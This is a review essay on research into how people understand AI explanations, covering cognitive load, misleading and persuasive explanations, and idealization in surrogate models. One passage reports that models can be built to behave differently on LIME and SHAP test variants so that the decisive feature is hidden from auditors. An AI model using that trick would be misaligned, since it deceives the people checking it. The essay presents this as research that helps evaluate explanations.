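New concepts added by far the most time. Repetition had no statistically significant effect. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the effect of length was significant for foods or for medicines, but the two estimates are similar.

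A concept here was a combination of conditions that appeared repeatedly in the rules. Sometimes the rules defined it on a separate line and then used its name, and sometimes they spelled it out each time. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when it was spelled out. The lender could, for example, define a "secured applicant" as someone who has low debts or a guarantor, and then write that it approves secured applicants with high incomes. This is accurate and looks tidy, but Lage and colleagues' result suggests that Ana would read the rule faster without the new term.

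That result seems to conflict with Miller's point about chunks, since a name should leave less to remember. But a chunk probably helps only people who already know it, because a new definition is one more thing to learn. Lage and colleagues did not test familiar concepts, however, and they suggest that separate definitions may simply have made the rules harder to scan.

Computed measures of explanation quality can easily miss this difference. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and lists parsimony among the qualities they assess. A measure that only counted lines would count a new definition the same as any other line, even though a new concept took participants about five times as long to process.

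None of these additions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and they generally handled longer and more complicated rules by spending more time on them. But in pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when participants had to answer quickly. An explanation that Ana could use at home might therefore be too much for her at a bank counter with a queue behind her.

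Participants also took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether changing one fact would alter the outcome than to predict a recommendation, and they got it wrong more often. A refused applicant faces the first kind of question when she wonders whether a higher income would be enough.

### What people miss when they can see a model's workings

Explanations can also affect what people notice about a case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some people saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others one that used eight. Half of the participants could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot in the two-fact model, while the rest saw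 only the predicted price. The predictions were almost always the same in every condition.

In the first two experiments, people were best at guessing the model's predictions when they saw the weights of the two-fact model. They were worst when they saw all eight weights, worse even than people who saw no weights. Seeing a simple model's workings did not help people decide when to rely on it. They followed its predictions no more closely than those of the eight-fact model with hidden weights, though following them more closely would have made their price estimates more accurate.

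Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then tested whether people would notice a large mistake by the model. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People who could see the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who could not.

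In the third experiment, participants estimated the price of every apartment before they learned that there was a model, and could later revise their estimates. This time, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected the mistake. In the fourth experiment, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, participants again corrected the model less if they saw the weights, but with it the difference was not statistically significant.

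Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the missed mistakes to information overload, but they inferred this from people's price estimates and did not measure mental load. They considered another explanation for the first two experiments, in which participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. People who could see the weights guessed higher, which may have raised their final estimates. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the difference remained, so the guesses cannot fully explain it.

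Having too many items to take in doesn't explain the fourth experiment well, though, because participants saw the weights of only two facts, which is within even Cowan's lower limit. In the earlier experiments, too, using eight facts instead of two had no strong effect on how well people caught the mistake. A more modest explanation is that the weights drew people's attention to the calculation and away from the odd apartment. The warning would have directed their attention to the apartment, as would pricing it before seeing the model.

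Eight weights overloaded people when they tried to predict the model's output, because they had to use all the weights at once, multiplying and adding eight quantities in their heads.

### Why delivery riders accept a fine

At work, algorithms may allocate jobs and penalize workers without a human manager. Yang, Lu and Cooke (2025), in *Demystifying AI for the workforce*, studied 1,107 delivery riders who read about an automated system that had fined a rider. They compared counterfactual explanations with factual ones, and explanations of the particular case with explanations of the general rule.

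The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo gives examples of the wording. A factual explanation was that the delivery was three minutes late and the rules required a fine. A counterfactual one added that the rider could have avoided the fine by accepting only orders he could complete on time. A case-specific explanation gave the exact delay of 3 minutes and 15 seconds, while a general one was that late deliveries usually lead to fines.

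Counterfactual explanations and personal details each increased acceptance of the decision, but combining the two reduced these benefits. A follow-up study with a simpler scenario produced the same pattern.

It is less clear how harmful the combination was, because the paper's abstract fits two possibilities. Suppose riders rated their acceptance at 3 out of 7 with a general, factual explanation, and at 4 when the explanation was either counterfactual or personal. If they rated it at 4.5 when the explanation was both, each feature would have added less when combined with the other, but the combination would still be the best option. If they rated it at 3.5, the combination would be worse than either feature alone. Press accounts describe the second result. Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026) refers to a drop in acceptance when riders receive both kinds of information, and Dong-A Ilbo reports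 that these riders resisted the decision.

Yang and colleagues explain the result with cognitive load theory. Lu, one of the three researchers, told Macquarie University that the mental effort of processing both kinds of information outweighs their benefit. However, the outcomes in the abstract are acceptance of the decision and relations with management, and neither the abstract nor the public accounts mention measuring mental effort. The researchers therefore seem to have inferred overload from the drop in acceptance.

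Something other than overload may explain the drop. An exact delay and one piece of advice are not much information, and a simpler scenario would probably weaken any effect of overload. Dong-A Ilbo reports that some riders saw the combined explanation as unnecessary interference. A rider who reads that he was 3 minutes and 15 seconds late and should have turned down the order may resent the message even though he understands it perfectly.

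The illustration in *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, also mixes several possible causes. Its example of an overwhelming message tells a rider called Alex that his "latency" has increased relative to a global average and that his acceptance rate has deviated from "the optimal algorithm". Its example of a good message advises him to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. The bad message is full of jargon and contains no counterfactual, while the good one is both personal and close to a counterfactual. The contrast supports plain language, but it does not show the harm of combining the two kinds of explanation.

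Acceptance is also a poor measure of understanding. A rider may accept a fine because the explanation sounds official, without learning what triggered it. If the system fined him by mistake, a good explanation should help him see that and make him less willing to accept the fine. The journal's summary describes the experiment as also testing understanding, but the findings in the abstract concern acceptance and management relations.

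### Length, structure or relevance

The evidence suggests that an explanation's structure affects how much a listener can take in more than its length does. An additional line slowed Lage and colleagues' participants by about one second, while a new concept slowed them by about six. Length becomes an obstacle when a listener has to use all the parts together, as with the eight weights in the apartment model, or when she has little time. Kulesza and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the longest explanations led to some of the best mental models among people who had plenty of time, but their sample is too small to establish the point on its own.

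Relevance probably matters too, though none of these experiments varied it while keeping length and structure the same. The best evidence is indirect. The apartment model had only a few weights, and they were accurate, but they were of little use for spotting that an apartment had too many bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding such details until the user asks for them, a form of progressive disclosure.

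A slightly longer letter would therefore do Ana little harm if it spared her some of the work of combining facts. "Income, debts, no guarantor" is very short, but she would have to guess how the three are connected. From the full rule, she could see the connection and work out what would happen if only her income rose. "You would need a high income, and with your present debts you would also need a guarantor" is about as long as the rule and gives her that answer directly, but unlike the rule, it leaves out what would happen if she paid off her debts.

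## Do explanations that are easy to understand mislead people?

People can like an explanation, feel sure they understand it, and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers therefore try to distinguish how much people like an explanation, how confident it makes them, and whether they judge correctly afterwards. Only people's judgements can show whether an explanation has misled them, but liking and confidence are easier to measure because a researcher only has to ask.

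### One cause or several

In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain an alien patient's two symptoms. The patient could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two diseases that each caused one. When participants didn't know how common the diseases were, they strongly preferred the single-disease explanation.

Two causes can be more probable than one. Suppose that 1 alien in 1,000 has the disease that causes both symptoms, while each of the other diseases affects 1 alien in 20. If those two diseases occur independently, 1 alien in 400 has both, so the two-disease explanation is 2.5 times as probable. Lombrozo found that many participants who had information about frequency still chose the single disease when two were more likely. They gave up the simpler explanation only when the frequencies clearly favoured the complex one.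 The preference also affected beliefs about frequency, as some people who had chosen an improbable single disease went on to overestimate how common it was.

Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues found a different pattern in *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (2017), where they asked people to rate real answers to real questions, many of them from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. People preferred answers that described more causal mechanisms, and simplicity did not predict high ratings. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable.

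This may be because the single disease in Lombrozo's task explains both symptoms completely, so a second disease adds only another assumption, whereas in an answer to an everyday question, another cause can explain something the first one doesn't. Samuel Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2019 that people use simplicity to judge how probable an explanation was to begin with, and complexity to judge how well it fits what happened. A year later, Jonathan Lim and Daniel Oppenheimer reported that people prefer explanations that are about as complex as the event they explain.

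Ana might therefore be satisfied with one reason if she thinks loan refusals are simple, and want several if she thinks credit scoring is complicated. But the number of reasons she needs depends on the lender's rule.

### Noticing what is missing

A short explanation would do less harm if listeners noticed what it left out. *Explanatory Completeness*, a 2020 paper by Joanna Korman and Sangeet Khemlani, found that people judge a description less complete if its causal chain has a gap. For example, "A causes B and B causes C" seems more complete than "A causes X and B causes C", because the second does not connect its two halves.

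"Your income is too low" has no such gap, because it connects a cause directly to the refusal. If people detect incompleteness by looking for gaps in the causal chain, they will easily miss a second cause that the letter doesn't mention, such as debts. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people also treat a feeling of clarity as a signal to stop inquiring.

People are poor judges of their own understanding even when nobody has given them an explanation. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for the belief that one understands a mechanism better than one does. They asked participants to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower.

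To test whether the fall in ratings only showed that a difficult writing task makes people modest, Rozenblit and Keil applied the same method to other kinds of knowledge, including the capitals of countries, the plots of films and procedures such as cooking a dish. Ratings fell less or not at all for these subjects, so the illusion seems to be strongest for mechanisms. They suggest this is partly because people can see a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

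The lender could also use this method to test its refusal letter, by asking Ana to describe how it makes lending decisions. She might discover that she can't, even though she would probably say the letter was clear.

### True explanations and false conclusions

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people read too much into explanations of AI decisions. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about a home health system that used measurements such as glucose level and body mass index to classify people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease.

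For 101 participants, the system was a logistic regression, which converted a weighted sum of seven measurements into a probability. For the other 99, it was a decision tree that used only three measurements. Both models were simple enough to inspect directly, so Xuan and colleagues could make sure that every explanation was faithful. Any false conclusion a participant drew therefore could not have come from a false statement in an explanation.

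Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different patient and disease. One was a bar chart of feature importance for the model overall, and another was a counterfactual for one patient. The third was a decision-surface plot, which showed how one patient's prediction would change if two measurements varied and the rest stayed the same. The fourth was the model's structure, shown either as an equation with a table of weights or as a drawing of the tree.

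Participants then judged two statements about each explanation, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about information in the explanation. The other was about something relevant that the explanation omitted, so its correct answer was always "cannot infer". For example, the importance chart ranked the measurements but did not show whether a higher value would raise or lower the predicted risk.

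| Explanation | Left unsaid | Read stated information correctly | Recognized what was unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-surface plot | How important the two measurements are | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | The direction of a measurement's effect | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | How important the changed measurements are | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | The combined impact of the measurements | 50% | about 27% |

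The three approximate figures are estimates that follow from the 39% for counterfactuals and the coefficients of the paper's regression analysis.

Participants were much better at identifying what an explanation stated than at recognizing what it left unstated. For three of the four explanations, they recognized the unstated information less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the three answers. People who scored well on the stated information did no better on the unstated information than people who scored badly.

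Ben could make the same kind of mistake if a letter truthfully told him that he would have got the loan with a guarantor. He might conclude that guarantors matter most to the lender. But changing an applicant's income alters the decision for three of the four combinations of the other two facts, while adding or removing a guarantor alters it for only one.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For all four kinds of explanation, participants who answered correctly about the stated information were more confident than those who answered incorrectly. On the unsaid information, those who answered incorrectly tended to be more confident, but the difference was statistically significant only for feature importance and model structure.

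People's preferences followed a different pattern again. They found the importance chart and the decision-surface plot easier to understand than the counterfactual and the model structure. They were least likely to find the counterfactual detailed enough, yet they recognized its limits more often than those of the other explanations. Perhaps people read less into an explanation when they think it lacks detail, although the experiment did not test this.

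Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that easily understood explanations are more misleading. Counterfactuals were harder to read than the two charts and led to fewer false conclusions. But model structure was the hardest to read, and in their regression neither chart did significantly worse than model structure on the unsaid information. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can be easy to read and still mislead, but it does not establish that making one harder to read would help.

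It also doesn't show how many of the false conclusions came from the explanations. One of the statements about feature importance was that increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people already believe something like this and could have answered "true" without looking at the chart. A group that judged the statements with no explanation would have shown how common such answers are.

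Some participants may also have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like admitting defeat. It was the correct answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Xuan and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were making an effort and did not use it as an easy way out, but a reluctance to choose it would produce the same low number.

Xuan and colleagues recommend that designers state an explanation's limits and pair it with other explanations that fill the gaps. Stating the limits would also remove some of the ambiguity in their experiment, because a participant who still answered "true" could not have overlooked the omission.

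### Experts and longer answers

A technical background helped participants in this experiment read the stated information, but it had no significant effect on whether they recognized what was left unsaid. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, reports similar problems among professional data scientists who used SHAP and a tool that shows how a more transparent kind of model works. The researchers watched some of them work on a dataset with deliberate faults and surveyed a larger group. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

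Kaur and colleagues did not compare data scientists with lay people, so expertise may still have helped. But an engineer looking for a fault has more reason than most people to question a chart. If she takes a plausible pattern as confirmation that the model works, she can miss the fault that the explanation was meant to help her find.

An explanation's length, like its simplicity, can make people overconfident in an AI's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence in each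 answer, people's estimates became more accurate.

A long letter may therefore mislead Ana as easily as a short one if she takes its length as a sign that somebody considered her case carefully. She can read the whole letter and still learn few relevant facts.

### The format people choose

Designers can also change how an explanation looks without making it much shorter. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of laying out a language model's reasoning. GPT-5 worked through problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research in all six formats. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept 27 of 140 problems, all of which the model had solved correctly every time. They then planted a single error in some of the reasoning texts.

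The researchers recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. Participants looked for errors in correct and altered texts. In other tasks, they identified the important steps and rated how easy each format was to understand and how far they would rely on it. At the end, they chose the format they liked best overall.

| Format | Chosen as best | False alarms on correct texts | Planted errors located | Ease of understanding, out of 5 |
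|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Several attempts with a majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats with an explicit structure but check reasoning better when it is presented in plain steps. The format with a plan was the most popular, but participants located only 57.1% of the planted errors in it, compared with 95.5% in plain steps.

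The evidence that people preferred structure is weak, however. The plan received 13 of 50 votes and plain steps received 11. Participants also chose the best format for eight specific purposes, such as following the steps or detecting errors. Across these, plain steps received 91 votes, the plan 87 and the series of smaller problems 83.

The series of smaller problems doesn't fit the conclusion well either. More participants named it than any other format as the best for locating errors, and they were nearly right, because it came second with 90.5%. Its weakness was a high rate of false alarms, in which a participant reported an error in a correct text. But each participant checked one problem in each format, so every rate in the table is based on at most 50 judgements. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could come from as few as 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24 judgements, a difference that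 chance could easily produce. The main text contains no significance tests for these comparisons.

The 38-percentage-point gap between the plan and plain steps in locating errors is more substantial. This may be because a plan shows how the reasoning is organized but not which parts matter. About 60% of participants noticed a change of approach in the planned texts, roughly as many as in plain steps, and they agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer.

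Some of the other error rates are harder to compare because they cover different mixes of tasks. In the factual problems, the researchers planted errors only in the series of smaller problems and the template format. The template format may have had the lowest error rate partly because the factual problems required participants to read more.

This experiment also provides little support for the idea that easily understood explanations mislead people. Participants found plain steps the easiest format to understand, gave them the highest rating for reliance (4.04 out of 5), and made the fewest mistakes with them. A format that looks organized is not necessarily easy to follow.

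People can also misjudge what helps them learn. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants learned about electrical circuits by themselves, with machine-written explanations, or with concise explanations by experts. They later worked on problems in two related subjects. The machine-written explanations received higher ratings for quality but gave learners no advantage over studying alone. The experts' concise explanations helped learners who performed better at the start. These results are exploratory, but they are evidence against a general rule that short explanations mislead and longer ones teach.

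### Two versions of the persuasion paradox

A fluent explanation could make people more confident in an AI's answer without helping them tell whether it is right. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles, each a grid of nine panels with one missing. They chose an answer on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap marking the parts of the image that influenced the AI's answer. After each stage, participants could change their answer and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

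The explanations made participants slightly more confident but no more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer, then stayed almost the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues called this the persuasion paradox. In the first version of their paper, they described it as a general effect in which fluent explanations increase confidence and reliance on AI but don't reliably improve accuracy, and sometimes reduce it. The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, no longer makes this broad claim because of the results of the two larger experiments.

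The second experiment used similar visual puzzles, and the third used verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each group of 20 people received a different kind of support and answered ten questions. The AI was right about six of them, so anyone who always followed it would score 60%. Instead of an explanation, some groups saw the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer.

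| What people saw | Accuracy on visual puzzles | Accuracy on LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% | not tested |
| Answer and expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw a language-model explanation corrected the AI's wrong answers in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. These rates correspond to about 13 and 30 corrections in 80 opportunities. The first version presented this difference as evidence that explanations hide errors.

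In the revised analysis, accuracy on the visual puzzles no longer differs significantly among the four kinds of AI support. How often people recovered from the AI's errors doesn't differ significantly either, though the p-value is 0.055. If the kinds of support had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. Explanations may still have made errors harder to catch, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

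The first version reported highly significant differences because its tests covered six groups. In one, people worked without AI, and only 24.6% of their answers were correct. Another was a hypothetical policy that accepted the AI's answer when the AI was clearly more confident in it than in any alternative, and otherwise used a person's answer. This policy scored 69.5%. Including such a low score and such a high one could make the test significant even if the four kinds of support had the same effect. The policy was also not a separate group of people, because Cohen and colleagues calculated its results from the responses of the 20 participants who saw probabilities.

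According to an appendix to the revised version, the language-model explanations accompanied answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a separate neural network. The researchers selected the ten puzzles for each group separately so that every group had six right answers and four wrong ones. Some groups may therefore have had harder puzzles than others, or wrong answers that were easier to spot.

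The LSAT results contradict the general form of the paradox. People who read language-model explanations were by far the most accurate, and they were the only participants to do better than the AI alone. They accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw no explanation. If the explanations had merely persuaded people to agree with the AI, they would have corrected fewer of its wrong answers.

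Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal problem, whereas people solving a visual puzzle have to translate the words back into shapes. Another possible reason is that, for the LSAT questions, the researchers asked the language model for one or two sentences about every answer choice and showed participants the text unedited. People could compare the arguments for all four choices, which is more useful for catching a mistake than seeing an argument only for the AI's choice.

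In both experiments, the kind of support that participants rated clearest also produced the highest accuracy in the table. For visual puzzles this was probabilities, rated 4.42 out of 5 for clarity, and for LSAT questions it was language-model explanations, rated 4.40. The first version nevertheless described trust, confidence and perceived clarity as poor predictors of how well people do with AI. These results do not support that claim, but three rated kinds of support per task are too few to prove the opposite.

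### When the system is wrong

Larger experiments suggest that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on whether the AI is right. In experiments with more than 1,500 participants, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was correct and worsened them when it was wrong. The two effects almost cancelled out. None of the explanations led to significantly better results than showing people how confident the AI was.

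Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found the same pattern among 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, and lowered it in the other 27%. The loss in those cases would have to be about 17 points to cancel out the gain, because the AI was wrong less often than it was right.

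If the AI were less accurate, a smaller loss would make the explanations harmful on balance: any loss above 6.3 points if it were right only half the time. The same explanation can therefore improve decisions in one hospital and worsen them in another where the AI is less accurate, even if it is equally clear in both.

An explanation can produce this pattern just by making people agree with the system more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) examines this by showing people an AI's predictions either alone or with neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations. Narrative explanations made people rely more on the AI but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. The extreme version contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so its effects may not be due to persuasiveness alone.

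People's average accuracy across all decisions may not show whether they understand an explanation or just agree with the system. If the system is usually right, people who agree with it more often will make better decisions on average. A test of understanding therefore has to include cases where the system is wrong and measure how often people notice.

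## When is a simplification honest?

Philosophers of science distinguish simplifying by abstraction, which leaves something out, from simplifying by idealization, which deliberately introduces something false. The London Underground map does both. It omits most of the streets above the tunnels, and it draws winding tunnels as straight lines. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses the map as an example of idealization because the straight lines misrepresent the layout.

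Abstraction makes an explanation less complete, and idealization makes it less sound. If the lender tells Ana that her income was too low, it abstracts by leaving out her debts and her missing guarantor. If it tells her "We approve applicants with high incomes", it idealizes by treating debts and guarantors as if they never mattered, although they did matter in Ben's case.

The difference between leaving information out and misstating it is easy to miss in a chart. A feature-importance chart that shows only the three highest scores leaves out the other features, while one that scores those features at zero is false if they had any influence on the decision.

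Truth alone does not make a simplification honest. "Your income is too low" is true, but it could lead Ana to apply again and be refused a second time. Physics teachers, by contrast, teach equations they know to be false, and few people would accuse them of deceiving their students.

### Why scientists keep false equations

The standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T:

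PV = nRT

R is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. "There are no such molecules", the philosopher Catherine Elgin wrote, in a passage quoted by Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a stands for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they occupy. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the pressures from the two equations differ by less than half a percent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. The ideal gas law is therefore good enough for thin gases but badly wrong for dense ones, and physicists know roughly where it stops working.

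Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, holds that an explanation should contain only the factors that made a difference to the event. To test a factor, one removes it and checks whether the remaining factors still imply the event. If they do, the explanation may omit that factor or even misstate it. Sullivan describes how the ideal gas law passes a test of this kind. Physicists can extend the law into a series in which each new term accounts for interactions between molecules in more detail:

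PV/(nRT) = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

In a thin gas, n/V is small, so the added terms almost vanish and leave the ideal gas law. For Strevens, the false assumption is also informative, because a physicist who sees the interactions set to zero learns that they don't matter here, which is harder to see in an equation that includes them.

Elgin calls such claims "felicitous falsehoods". In her view, they help by drawing attention to features the model shares with the real thing, which a more accurate description might bury in detail.

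Angela Potochnik allows larger departures from the truth. One of her examples, which Fleisher retells, concerns vampire bats. These bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. To explain how this behaviour could evolve, biologists model it as a repeated game between two bats, in which helping those who help in return pays off in the long run. The model assumes that the bats reproduce asexually and that their population is infinite. Real bats reproduce sexually, and their populations are finite, so both sexual reproduction and chance affect how a trait spreads. Potochnik argues that biologists set these influences aside precisely because they make a difference and would otherwise obscure the benefit of returning favours.

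The two accounts can differ on "We approve applicants with high incomes". Debts make a difference to the lender's decisions, so the sentence fails Strevens's test as a description of the lender's policy. Potochnik's account could allow it for a journalist who wants to know what the lender mainly looks at, since income affects more decisions than either of the other facts. The sentence would not help Ana, who needs to know about the kind of case it gets wrong.

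### Are surrogate models idealizations?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of opaque models must be wrong, and that high-stakes decisions should therefore not rely on such models. In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues compared explanations produced after the fact to fool's gold. They argued that such explanations need not contain the actual reasons for a prediction, and so leave people with the false impression that they understand it.

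Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and restates it as an argument:

- A surrogate model does not compute the same function as the original.
- It does not always give the same output as the original.
- An explanation with both of these defects probably provides no significant understanding.
- Therefore, surrogate models provide no significant understanding.

He accepts the first two premises. A readable surrogate that always agreed with the original would make the original unnecessary. He rejects the third because the ideal gas law also works differently from a real gas and sometimes gives the wrong answer, yet a student who learns it understands gases better.

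Fleisher looks for three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealization: it makes the model simple enough to grasp, it makes clear which factors don't matter, and it focuses attention on the causes that interest the listener. He treats these as evidence only if the model also predicts well, since anyone can invent a simple falsehood. He finds all three signs in LIME. Its equations are simple enough to work out with pen and paper, it sets the weights of unimportant features to zero, and it concentrates on small changes to the case at hand.

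These signs are less reassuring when the listener is an applicant. As Fleisher explains, a competent user sees at once that a zero can't be literally true, which is why it can show that a factor doesn't matter. A physicist, for example, knows that real molecules interact. But Ana doesn't know whether the lender considers debts, so she would take a zero next to her debts to mean that the lender ignores them.

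Fleisher's defence of small changes has a similar problem. He argues that an applicant would rather hear about a small increase in income than about an enormous change in her loans, because she is more likely to be able to make the smaller change. But no single change would get Ana the loan, so an explanation limited to her closest alternatives leaves out the combination she needs.

Another objection is that a surrogate can match the original's outputs for unrelated reasons. Suppose that all the lender's high-income applicants are over 40 and all the others are younger. "Approve if the applicant is over 40" would then match the lender's decisions as often as "approve if income is high", even though the lender never asks about age. A model's predictions can match the facts by a similar accident. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes models that diagnosed Covid-19 accurately from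 chest X-rays, but many of these models relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

One way to check an explanation is to change the inputs one at a time. If the lender's decision stays the same when only the applicant's age changes, that rules out age as the reason. LIME also gets its evidence by altering a case and running the original model on the variants. However, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can defeat this method by building a model that behaves differently on artificial variants than on real cases. They used such models to hide the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP.

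Fleisher replies that scientists are in the same position. They can't check their models of subatomic particles against a complete description of the particles, so they judge the models by how well they predict and explain. AI developers may be able to do better, because they can run the original system on any input as many times as they like. This makes a surrogate easier to test than most scientific models, and gives developers less excuse for not testing it.

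Fleisher concedes that current methods often disagree with one another and that successful uses may be rare. His argument therefore shows that a surrogate can provide understanding, not that any particular one does.

He also sets a stricter condition for explanations given to the people a decision affects. If a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, income must in fact have driven the decision, and she must be able to understand the explanation. Otherwise, he argues, the lender has not respected her right to an explanation.

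This condition limits how far an explainer can go in making a decision sound sensible. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" In its example, a system recommends a change in a patient's medication, and the staff want a clinical rationale more than a list of SHAP scores. Such a rationale can be useful, and the paper presents its approach as a complement to existing methods. But a sound medical reason for the change isn't necessarily the reason the system recommended it, and presenting it as such would be dishonest.

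Grote doubts that patients need explanations of individual outputs. He would give them general information about how the model works, through a consent form or a doctor, because interpreting charts and statistics is too much of a burden for them. This may suit a patient who trusts her doctor to weigh the model's advice, but it would not help Ana find out why the lender refused her.

### The purpose of the explanation

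Sullivan accepts that false explanations can be useful but thinks researchers need a way to tell which ones are. She contrasts the ideal gas law with the Dutch health institute RIVM's model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the RIVM model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres and that nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This shortcut, which was later removed, shifted blame from highways to farms. Both models contained falsehoods, but the Dutch one was wrong about what people were using it to decide.

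The SIDEs framework evaluates an explanation in five stages: its purpose, the kind of idealization it uses, the values behind that kind, the rules that test for those values, and how the result is presented to the listener. An idealization succeeds only if it meets the standard at every stage and the stages fit together.

Sullivan illustrates how one could turn Strevens's account into rules. One rule requires the surrogate to give the same output as the original for every input. Another, which she calls elimination, requires that removing any combination of the features an explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged. Either rule can be relaxed so that it only has to hold with a certain probability.

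In the lender's case, these rules give quite different results. "Approve if income is high" matches the decision for seven of the eight kinds of applicant, so it fails the strict version of the first rule but would pass if 80% were enough. Sullivan suspects that even 80% is too low for a claim about causes. For elimination, removing a fact can mean switching it to its opposite. Switching debts, guarantor or both never changes the decision for the four kinds of applicant with low incomes, but at least one of these switches changes it for each of the four with high incomes. The income rule therefore predicts seven decisions correctly but gives a sufficient reason for only four.

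Ana's refusal is one of the four. "Your income was too low" passes the elimination test, as it passed the similar test of sufficiency. "Your debts were high and you had no guarantor" passes too, because those two facts were also enough for a refusal. The two explanations have no facts in common, and Ana couldn't learn from either one what would have got her the loan.

Sullivan's framework starts with an explanation's purpose, so it can account for differences in what the explanation must be accurate about. An explanation of why a model refused an applicant has to be accurate about the model. Advice on how to get a different result, which researchers call recourse, also has to be accurate about the world. Advice to earn more can describe the model perfectly and still fail if the applicant has to change jobs to follow it, because a new job resets their length of employment.

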